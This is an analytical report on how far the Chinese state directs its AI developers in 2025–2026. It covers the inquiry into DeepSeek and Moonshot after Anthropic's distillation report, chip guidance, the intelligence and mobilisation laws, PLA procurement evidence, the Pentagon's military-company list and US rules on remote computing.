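On 10 September 2026 the American developer Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese companies of sending its Claude models about 190 million requests so they could train their own models on the answers. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, lists more than 151 million requests for Alibaba, about 23 million for Moonshot and more than 12.1 million for DeepSeek, with DeepSeek's all falling within 14 days in July.

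For Chinese regulators, Anthropic's most serious allegation was that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded live questions from their own customers, who thought they were using a Chinese model. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot spread over 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

Some of this material was sensitive. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* recounts two of Anthropic's examples. In one, DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police bureau, including data for comparing a person's movements with police records. In the other, Moonshot relayed requests involving footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them near military facilities. According to Finance.ua's *DeepSeek і Moonshot AI потрапили під розслідування в Китаї*, Anthropic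 also found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of users, in at least twelve languages.

Twelve days later, The Information first reported the inquiry in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter. The Cyberspace Administration had summoned all seven companies, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It sent officials to their offices to interview senior executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. Officials feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States, possibly breaching China's data-security laws.

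Press accounts don't name the exact provisions. Article 11 of the 2023 measures forbids providers from illegally passing users' inputs to others, and Chinese privacy law generally requires a person's separate consent before a company sends their data abroad. Police records and footage of military sites could raise more serious questions, perhaps even under the state-secrets law. Secret forwarding would also undermine the filing system, because users would receive answers from a model that had never gone through it instead of the one officials tested.

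Alibaba accounted for roughly four-fifths of the requests Anthropic counted, yet Stan notes that it was not the focus of the inquiry. Officials seem to have been worried about data leaving China. If they had mainly objected to Chinese companies copying an American model, Alibaba would have been the obvious target. The inquiry began just before President Xi's visit to Washington, and Finance.ua suggests that Beijing could present it as a goodwill gesture, but that explains the choice of companies less well.

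The allegations come from a competitor. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is a good source for what reached Claude, but outsiders can't check how it linked particular accounts to particular companies. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvement in its Kimi K3 model. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly on the inquiry when it was first reported.

Investigators were still weighing how serious the violations were and why the companies had committed them, and had not decided on penalties, according to etnet's *AI股｜傳DeepSeek和月之暗面遭內地調查*. No penalty seems to have become public since. The regulator could fine the companies or order them to withdraw a product without going to court first. The inquiry shows that it can send officials into a leading developer within days when it thinks sensitive data has leaked. The regulator was investigating a suspected offence,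 and no account suggests that officials used their visits to discuss the companies' research.

### Guidance on chips

Officials' influence over chip purchases is harder to document. Article 6 of the 2023 measures encourages companies to adopt "safe and reliable" chips, without defining the phrase or requiring Chinese products. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the predecessor of the present national standard, required a supply-chain security assessment of the hardware and software behind a model. An assessor might well count dependence on an American supplier as a weakness, but this is an inference from the requirement's purpose.

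In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In September 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the regulator had gone further and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

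Regulators were less consistent about the more powerful H200. In January 2026, as Washington cleared the chip for sale to China, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents it was not permitted. Officials also reportedly told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Within about two weeks, Reuters' sources said Beijing had approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and had given DeepSeek conditional approval. By these accounts, officials moved from a near-ban to deciding case by case. The January reports don't show how many chips arrived or how officials treated later orders.

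DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei chips is the clearest reported example of pressure on one developer's research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that after DeepSeek released R1, authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers helping at its offices. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running the trained model). The failure reportedly contributed to the new model's delay.

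Training is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole run. Changing supplier also means rewriting software that engineers have tuned for Nvidia's hardware. A regulator's suggestion about which chips to buy can therefore take up a lot of researchers' time and affect which experiments they can run, whereas approval of a finished chatbot doesn't disrupt their work in this way.

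But DeepSeek was able to go back to Nvidia when Huawei's chips fell short. Officials had reportedly "encouraged" it to use Huawei's, and there is no account of them punishing the company for changing course. This direction was weak, and DeepSeek could set it aside when following it threatened to stop the research altogether.

More recently, DeepSeek and Zhipu have both been building systems around Huawei's Ascend processors, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. This is not by itself evidence of pressure from Chinese officials, because American export controls give both companies a strong commercial reason to work with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training.

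Other developers have got around the shortage by renting computing power abroad. Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than their competitors on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. A new American rule on those data centres threatens their access. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 had been due in November 2026 but could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

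These delays suggest why officials have not ordered every developer to train on Huawei chips, which would slow down the companies they want to succeed. Guidance on chip purchases is easier to enforce for inference, where DeepSeek could already use Huawei's processors, and at state-linked data centres, which have less freedom to ignore it.

None of these accounts of filing, the September inquiry or chip purchases describes an official setting a developer's research goals. Officials reportedly pressed DeepSeek to switch chips, but the company still chose what to build with them. Triolo expects 2027 to be the critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, officials will be able to insist on Huawei chips with much less harm to research, and a company in DeepSeek's position will have a weaker excuse for returning to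 Nvidia.

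## Military use of commercial models and the claim of compulsion

The People's Liberation Army also wants the models that China's private developers build. In 2025 its units asked suppliers for software based on DeepSeek, and in November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives described further requests that named models from Alibaba and Zhipu. Some American politicians conclude that Chinese AI companies have to serve the military. If they are right, the state already directs part of the developers' work. Purchase notices alone can't establish that the companies were compelled, because an army can download an open-weight model without asking its developer.

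### Military-civil fusion

The policy behind these purchases is usually called military-civil fusion, a national strategy of sharing technology, companies and staff between the civilian economy and the armed forces. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made the strategy central to his defence policy. Deng mainly wanted the arms industry to help the economy, whereas Xi also wants the military to use civilian technology. In January 2017 the party leadership created a central commission for military-civil fusion, headed by Xi, to coordinate the policy. The commission was senior to both the ministries and the individual armed services.

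Officials pursue fusion in several ways. They have changed military procurement so that civilian companies can compete for contracts. China's 2017 Standardisation Law commits the state to making military and civilian technical standards more interchangeable, so that parts and programs made for one market can work in the other. Universities run laboratories with defence companies or sign research agreements with them, as Tsinghua has done with two state aerospace groups. Local governments fund companies that sell to both markets and set up industrial parks for them.

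Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, has benefited from several of these at once. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily. It later sold a combat drone to the army's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. But Tengden's founder came from the arms industry, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came from a hedge fund, and DeepSeek's main product is a general-purpose model.

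Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues do not know why, but they find that the goals have stayed the same. One likely reason is that the term helped American officials justify restrictions on Chinese companies. The party's 2022 congress report called for "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", a phrase with much the same meaning. The older term still appears in the Standardisation Law.

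Fusion, as described here, mostly works by making military business easier and more profitable. Such a policy can attract many companies without forcing any to take part, so the claim that companies are compelled must rest on something else, usually a law.

### What the law can demand

People who argue that no Chinese company can refuse the state most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, all organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies "request" or "require" necessary help from them, since the Chinese verb, 要求, can mean either. These agencies include the state-security ministry, the police and the military's intelligence bodies.

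On the broad reading, this duty is enough to compel a company to help. It covers every company, the law defines intelligence work loosely, and an agency needs no court approval to ask for help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. A military intelligence officer could therefore ask DeepSeek for a customer's conversations or for help adapting a model, and its managers would have no obvious way to contest the request.

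The narrow reading starts from the words "in accordance with law". Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations, so on this view an agency needs a further legal basis for its demands. The duty also covers only intelligence work, not military work in general. A military unit that wants a chatbot for its office network is buying software, and Article 7 gives it no right to the developer's services. Penalties apply to obstruction, and it isn't clear that declining a contract counts as obstruction.

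Lawyers have already argued about compulsion in the case of Huawei. In 2018 the company gave American regulators a legal opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law did not oblige Huawei to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the statutes are a poor guide to what the state can make a company do, because few institutions in China could stop officials who exceeded their legal powers.

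Clarke's point matters most for predicting how a company would behave. DeepSeek would probably comply with a serious demand from an intelligence agency, whatever its lawyers thought of Article 7. But that is not evidence that officials have made such a demand, and the law contains no standing order for AI developers to work for the army.

The National Defence Mobilisation Law gives the state much greater power, but mostly in a crisis. Under its 2010 text, the national legislature's standing committee can order mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. Companies must then carry out the tasks they are given. Articles 54 and 55 let the state requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, which owners must hand over in return for compensation. The state can also take control of whole sectors, including information networks.

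Alibaba's data centres would clearly fall within these powers. It is less clear whether model weights count as "other materials", but officials who had taken over the servers would probably soon get access to the weights anyway. In peacetime, Article 5 requires organisations to complete preparations for mobilisation "in accordance with law". This could be read broadly as a duty to get models ready for the army now. On a narrower reading, companies owe only the preparations that a specific rule assigns to them, and no published rule is known to assign any to AI developers.

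China has not issued a national mobilisation order under this law. For now, the law matters mainly because in a war, for example over Taiwan, the difference between private and state developers could disappear within days.

Technology companies do have to give the state one kind of help routinely. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days. This is compulsion in the ordinary sense, but it concerns flaws in a company's own products, and a developer can comply without doing any research for the military.

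### The House committees' report

The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on 20 November. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, wrote it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they recommend banning Chinese models from US government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

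The investigation began in April 2026 and was mainly about American companies. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, about their use of Chinese open-weight models. They also received classified briefings and met federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. None of the report's five main findings is about Chinese military purchases as such. The material on Zhipu and the army is in a separate annex. Another annex is classified, so the chairmen may have evidence the public can't check.

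IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes three of the military purchasing records.

| Date of notice | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models to run on a military office network, with room for local adaptation |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for a command system, able to run both |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A model for a cyber range |

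A cyber range is a closed set of computer systems where people practise attacking and defending networks. The July notice is the most worrying of the three because it was for a model that could support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". But it was still a request for training equipment, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

The January notice is the weakest evidence about the developers. It asked for servers, so a hardware company could meet the request by supplying machines with enough memory and the right chips. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba would need to know about the sale.

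The October 2024 notice is harder to dismiss. By then, Zhipu had released some of its smaller GLM models openly but kept its most capable one closed. If the military wanted the closed model on its own network, Zhipu or an authorized reseller would have had to supply it. Zhipu has many public-sector customers, so this could have been an ordinary sale, which would show that Zhipu was willing to do business with the army but not that anyone had forced it to.

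### The visits to Zhipu

The committees' most direct evidence of contact is their report that individuals associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a channel to each other. In American intelligence assessments, "moderate confidence" usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated to justify high confidence.

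The visits are significant because of the unit's parent organisation. The report's annex links Zhipu to the army's Cyberspace Force, which gathers intelligence and runs offensive cyber operations. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force*, the force has five regional bases for technical reconnaissance and a separate base that oversees its hackers. Such a force would want Zhipu's newest open-weight model. The chairmen cite an American developer's September 2026 finding that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

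But IANS notes that the committees gave no account of what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have come to place an order, to ask for technical support with a model they had already downloaded, to learn about software flaws the model had found, or to give Zhipu instructions. Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law would let a military intelligence body ask for help with intelligence work, so a demand would have a legal basis. "Channel" is a reasonable word for such repeated contact, and the committees did not claim to know who was giving orders to whom.

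Zhipu's history offers some evidence of close ties to the security services. Four of its founders worked on a research project between 2018 and 2021 that a Beijing technology institute helped fund, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*. The project studied how to analyse social media, detect events and map people's connections, and included a knowledge base of "China-related key persons". In a public alert on 30 September 2026, Britain's MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security.

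The project had a total budget of 2.94 million yuan, and China's main public science foundation paid for part of it. MI5 did not mention Zhipu, and it is not clear what the founders knew about the institute. Grants like this one fund much academic research, and academics choose whether to apply for them. The history makes later contact with the intelligence services less surprising, but it doesn't show that the August visit involved an order.

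The US government had already restricted Zhipu's access to American technology in 2025, saying the company had helped the Chinese military with AI research. Zhipu said the decision "lacked factual basis". Several Chinese local governments also own shares in the company. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the army has a similar relationship with MiniMax or Moonshot.

### Who wins the army's AI contracts

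A few striking notices can give a misleading picture of what an army buys. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices through keyword searches and sorted them with the help of language models, checking a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly, so the contracts cover drones, virtual reality, logistics and robotics as well as language models.

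The notices named 1,560 winners. The researchers used company websites and business registers to sort the 338 that won at least two contracts into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| Type of supplier | Number | Contracts won | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
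| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of these suppliers and won a little under half of the contracts, but only 26% of the known contract value. State companies got most of the money, and 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The numbers for state-owned companies in the second and third columns are derived from the study's other figures.

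Even 26% probably overstates the share of truly independent companies. The researchers relied on what companies reported about themselves and expect many vendors to have indirect or hidden links to the state. Tengden counts as a nontraditional vendor even though two provincial-level governments have invested in it. The data also leave out classified contracts, and a gap in the records for early 2023 makes the growth in purchases hard to measure.

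None of the private suppliers the study singles out is a leading model developer. iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company with close links to the better-known iFlytek, won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor. PIESAT works on satellite data, and JOUAV makes drones. Tsinghua, where Zhipu began, won seven contracts. The data end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek released R1, so they provide little evidence about the army's present interest in DeepSeek.

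The best public evidence of military use of commercial models comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. It found dozens of procurement documents in six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models, along with military research papers and some pilot systems. The foundation acknowledges that this is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters also reviewed military notices and patents but could not verify every tender the foundation had seen. DeepSeek and the defence ministry did not answer Reuters's questions.

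Counts also depend heavily on what researchers look for. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, searched more than 850,000 military procurement records for two Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligent" and flagged 1,617 tenders since 2020. The Georgetown researchers found far more in only two years. Neither total shows how many purchases were from the seven leading developers.

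Companies compete to sell AI to the army. McFaul and colleagues found 3,789 organisations bidding for the contracts in their sample, well over twice as many as won one. They bid because a public contract can lead to more profitable private ones, and registered military suppliers also get subsidies and a better reputation. The contracts with published values totalled $535.5 million over two years. That is a lot for a small drone company, but DeepSeek raised more than ten times as much in June 2026.

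The army's punishments also suggest that companies supply it by choice. According to SecurityWeek, the authorities have disciplined cybersecurity suppliers by barring them from military tenders. A subsidiary of the security company Venustech was suspended from a regional command in August 2024 and from all military bidding in February 2025, and the ban was extended to Venustech itself in April 2026. A ban only hurts a company that wants to sell, so it would be an odd punishment if the army could simply order private companies to supply it.

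The army also publishes requests for technology it lacks. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of these requests for proposals from the same two years, covering command systems, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. CSET was struck by how openly the documents describe sensitive needs and thinks the army was probably trying to reach suppliers outside its usual circle. Foreign analysts can read the documents too, so the army would have less reason to publish such details if it could quietly tell the best companies what to build.

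This evidence suggests that most of the military AI market operates through paid contracts, though it does not rule out compulsion in classified work, which procurement studies cannot cover. The public record shows that China, like the United States, relies on contracts, although a column in Daily Sabah contrasts China's mandate that civilian technology serve the military with the US use of contracts and legal tools.

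### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the US defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to keep a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list from 134 companies to 188, including Alibaba and the search company Baidu for the first time. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026) reports that a ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect the same month.

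The legal tests cover much more than the weapons makers and army-owned companies that the name suggests. According to USC's *DoD 1260 List*, the university's copy of the list with the stated grounds, a company can qualify if it belongs to, is controlled by or acts on behalf of the Chinese military or a related authority. It can also qualify by contributing to military-civil fusion, which includes a broad set of connections to the defence industry. In both cases it must also do business in the United States.

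The Pentagon cites Alibaba's indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises central state-owned companies, and calls Alibaba a contributor to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with the industry ministry. It gives the same reasons for Baidu. In neither entry does it mention a sale to the army, a military research project or an order from an officer. By contrast, it cites a direct affiliation with the army for JOUAV, the drone maker with 12 contracts in the Georgetown data.

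Other companies qualified for the list because the government had named them "Little Giants", an award for promising smaller manufacturers and technology companies. Three of DeepSeek's investors, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom, are also on the list. These links may be good reasons for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere. But almost any large Chinese technology company deals with the industry ministry, so an affiliation with it is very weak evidence that a company works for the military, and even weaker evidence that it is forced to.

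Alibaba and the carmaker BYD both disputed their designations. American courts have ruled both ways on earlier listings. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the designation of the phone maker Xiaomi under a predecessor of Section 1260H. In September 2025 another judge let the Pentagon keep the drone maker DJI on the Section 1260H list because it contributed to China's defence industry, although he was not persuaded that the Communist Party owned or controlled it. A company can therefore lose in court without proof that the party or the army directs it.

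### What a purchase notice can show

Suppose an army unit issues a tender to run DeepSeek's model on its command system. The winning contractor downloads the weights, installs them on offline servers and trains the model further on military documents. DeepSeek isn't paid or notified, and it can't see what the unit does with the model or withdraw it.

This description is realistic for at least some of the work. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private IT company with 266 employees, has won some of the army's largest contracts for integrating DeepSeek. The army also doesn't need the developer's help to make a model more obedient. The House chairmen themselves warn that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

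The Chinese military's use of a Chinese model does not show that the developer was compelled to help, or even that it consented. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged it very likely that the Chinese military and defence industry had built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Beijing did not compel Meta to help, and Meta's licence at the time prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers still used its models.

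The same reasoning applies to the American companies the committees investigated. Anysphere built its main model on one from Moonshot, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Their choices show that the models are cheap and good. The army presumably likes them for the same reasons, and also because it can run them on an isolated network and adapt them freely.

The argument is weaker for closed models. ByteDance doesn't release the weights of most Doubao models, so a military unit that ran one on its own isolated servers would almost certainly have ByteDance's cooperation, unless someone had stolen the model. The same would be true of an unreleased DeepSeek model or a version that the developer had trained on military data. Such use would show that the developer was helping the army, but not whether it had agreed for money, out of patriotism or because it was afraid to refuse.

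Showing compulsion would require evidence of an order and of what happened to a company that resisted it. The clearest evidence would be a written instruction to a developer, or credible testimony from its staff that officials had told reluctant managers to take on military work. A penalty soon after a refusal would also be strong evidence, for example if the Cyberspace Administration held up a product filing, or officials denied a founder permission to travel, after the company turned down an army project. So would the transfer of staff to a military laboratory or a rule giving the army early access to every new model.

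A tender for DeepSeek falls outside the scale from restriction to command, because it requires nothing of the company. An order to train a model for the cyber range would be direction, and army officers running the training themselves would be command. The Zhipu visits might have involved direction. That depends on whether Zhipu's engineers afterwards changed a model, shared unpublished software flaws or did custom work for the unit, and whether the company was free to refuse.

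Secret orders would leave few public traces, so finding none is only weak evidence that they don't exist. But officials would struggle to hide that they were compelling all seven developers, because thousands of engineers work at these companies, some move abroad or join competitors, and Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax have to report to public shareholders. The most informative case would be a developer that refused to work with the military. There is no public report of one, so nobody outside China knows whether the army would have gone to another supplier or punished the company.

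## What drives the tightening

Observers give four main reasons for China's tighter hold on its AI companies: fear of losing staff and know-how, rivalry with the United States, alarm at what the newest models can do, and the party's general wish to control powerful firms. Forecasts of a security takeover in the United States depend on the third reason, because they assume that growing capability will push governments to take charge. If Beijing is mainly guarding trade secrets, its actions support those forecasts much less.

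### How to tell the explanations apart

The consultancy Trivium thought fear of leaks was behind Order No. 841, the 2026 exit rules. According to ETV Bharat, Trivium called the rules a sign of "just how serious China is about preventing the transfer of key tech". In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, President Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". If leaks are the main worry, officials should guard what companies keep secret, such as training code and experienced engineers, and care less about what is already public. They should also treat AI much like any other industry where China is ahead.

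Ryan Etzcorn, the consultant who called the draft export list "more than routine maintenance", puts more weight on rivalry. He told Bloomberg that Beijing was signalling that "steadier relations with the West do not mean it will stand still", according to The Straits Times. If Beijing is responding to American measures, it has good reason to act soon after them, say which ones it is responding to, and ease its own measures when Washington does.

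The Commerce Ministry cited the danger of misuse when it published the draft list. If that fear is driving the controls, they should depend on what a model can do, whoever the customer is. Officials should also be testing models for hacking or weapons skills before they are released in China.

One possible explanation is that the party wants control over any powerful company. Since 2017, its constitution has included the claim that the party leads everything. If this explanation is right, AI developers are simply the next targets after Ant and Didi. Officials would likely want board seats and a say in appointments and research, and would press companies that sell only in China as hard as those with foreign customers.

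### What came before what

The table lists Chinese measures alongside model releases and American actions, including those by companies. Some dates are those of the first press report, and officials had probably been working on most of the measures for months before then.

| Date | Models | American actions | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Tighter chip controls; AI Diffusion Rule | National AI Fund (early 2025) |
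| Mar 2025 | | | Advice to avoid the US |
| May 2025 | | End of enforcement plans for the Diffusion Rule; warning about Huawei chips | |
| Jul 2025 | | | Export catalogue revision without large models; summons to Nvidia |
| Sep 2025 | | Affiliates rule (29 Sep) | Reported halt to orders of an Nvidia chip |
| Oct 2025 | | | Rare-earth and battery controls (9 Oct) |
| Nov 2025 | | Suspension of the affiliates rule | Suspension of the October controls |
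| Dec 2025 | | Meta's deal for Manus | |
| Jan 2026 | | Clearance of Nvidia's H200 for China | Case-by-case approval of H200 purchases |
| Feb 2026 | | Distillation charges by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (spring) | | Order to unwind the Manus sale |
| May 2026 | | | Travel approval at private firms |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Longer Pentagon list (8 June); block on foreign users of Fable and Mythos (12 June) | Outbound investment rules; penalties on US companies (22 June); state stake in DeepSeek; talks on model access |
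| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 (summer) | | Order No. 841 signed; rules on human-like AI |
| Sep 2026 | | Distillation advisory (8 Sep); Anthropic's report (10 Sep) | Order No. 841 in force; inquiry at DeepSeek and Moonshot; travel approval for families |
| Oct 2026 | | | Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies (16 Oct) |
| Nov 2026 | | Data-centre rule (19 Nov) | More state money in DeepSeek |
| Dec 2026 | | Guidance on the data-centre rule (1 Dec) | Export catalogue still a draft |

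China openly retaliated twice in this period. A September 2025 rule extended American export restrictions to any company at least half-owned by firms already on certain lists (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). Ten days later China announced controls on rare earths and batteries, and a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the rule (Mondaq, *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials*, 2025). Both governments suspended their measures that November.

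The second case began when the Pentagon added Alibaba and others to its list of "Chinese military companies". Two weeks later, China took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement, and its Commerce Ministry put 10 American entities on an export restriction list. The ministry cited the Pentagon's list as a reason (MOFCOM 2026).

The new controls on AI staff, start-ups and models don't follow this pattern. Global Times reported that the ministry called the October 2026 draft a regular revision that targeted no country. The ministry published the draft three weeks after the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The American data-centre rule came a month after the draft, so it can't have caused the draft unless Chinese officials saw it coming.

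Chinese officials feared leaks before the alarm about Mythos. They were advising AI founders to avoid the United States a year before the Anthropic model appeared. In December 2025, also before the model appeared, Meta signed the Manus deal that led to the Chinese reviews.

The export catalogue is harder to interpret. In July 2025, six months after R1, the Commerce Ministry announced a revision that added one entry, on making battery cathode materials, and none on large models. That omission is weak evidence that R1 had not worried officials much, because the ministries had proposed the revision in January 2025 and had probably settled its contents before R1 became famous. Manus, Mythos and several much stronger Chinese models followed before October 2026, and any of them could have led the ministry to add AI.

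The order of events can rule out some causes but can't establish one. The table has a model release or an American action in 13 of its 24 months, so a Chinese measure would often follow one within weeks by chance. Both governments may also have been reacting to the improvement in Chinese models, which gave Washington more reason to restrict their developers' computing power and Beijing more reason to keep the technology at home.

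### Mythos and the fear of misuse

Anthropic designed Mythos for cybersecurity professionals. Two people familiar with the Chinese government's summer meetings told Reuters that authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests, according to The Straits Times. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese cybersecurity company and government supplier 360, has said China needs its own Mythos.

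This is the best direct evidence that a model's abilities have alarmed Chinese officials. But they reportedly fear Americans' use of an American model, Mythos, and keeping a Moonshot engineer in China doesn't protect a Chinese power grid from it. Officials who feared Mythos could respond by fixing software flaws or by pushing Chinese companies to catch up. They would have a reason to tighten control over those companies only if they expected one of them to build something similar. The summer meetings covered models that developers had not yet released, which suggests that officials were considering that possibility.

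In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone. Reuters said the Chinese talks took place over the month before 8 July, so they probably overlapped with this episode. The ban gave Beijing an example of a government restricting its best models, and it was a reminder that China could not count on access to American ones. Officials could have worried about losing access even if they thought Mythos was harmless.

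The Commerce Ministry justified its October draft by citing the risk of misuse. A spokesperson said AI that writes and alters malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, especially if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026) has a fuller version of the statement, in which the ministry also calls for countries to work together on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

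The draft's entries on malicious code and on AI that searches for software flaws fit this explanation well. But ChinaTalk groups the largest models with chip design, memory chips and computing clusters, as entries that mainly protect intellectual property rather than state security. The ranking test for models also includes how often people use a model and how cheaply its developer trained it. Those are signs of commercial success, and officials can learn little from them about how dangerous the model is.

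The exemptions are an even bigger problem for the ministry's explanation. A criminal abroad could still use a restricted Chinese model through an online interface, and developers could get automatic licences to release weights openly. An official who mainly feared hackers would probably restrict those two routes first. China's safety tests for public chatbots also have no separate category for hacking skills. Whatever its motives, the ministry had a reason to emphasise security, because international trade rules give governments more room to restrict exports on security grounds.

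### Chips and rented computing power

A great deal of American policy supports the rivalry explanation. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, tightened its rules on advanced chips in January 2025 and restricted more Chinese companies. Chinese developers could still rent such chips abroad. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024.

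The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of renting. It applies when a data centre anywhere in the world gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

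Seven hundred and fifty chips is very few for training a leading model. If each performed about 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% efficiency, they would take about two years to complete the 2 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates for the largest Chinese models.

Suppose a Malaysian company already rents 2,000 H100s to Moonshot. It would need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau treats switching chips to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs permission. Splitting the chips between two sites wouldn't avoid the requirement if the sites share workloads, because the bureau counts linked data centres together.

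The Malaysian company would also find it harder to buy more chips. Its supplier must ask about the data centre's customers, and if the company can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient has an American parent and the supplier files monthly reports. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the licence requirement for remote access also covers computing used to train or supply models for Chinese companies, so the Malaysian company couldn't avoid it by training a model itself and handing it to Moonshot.

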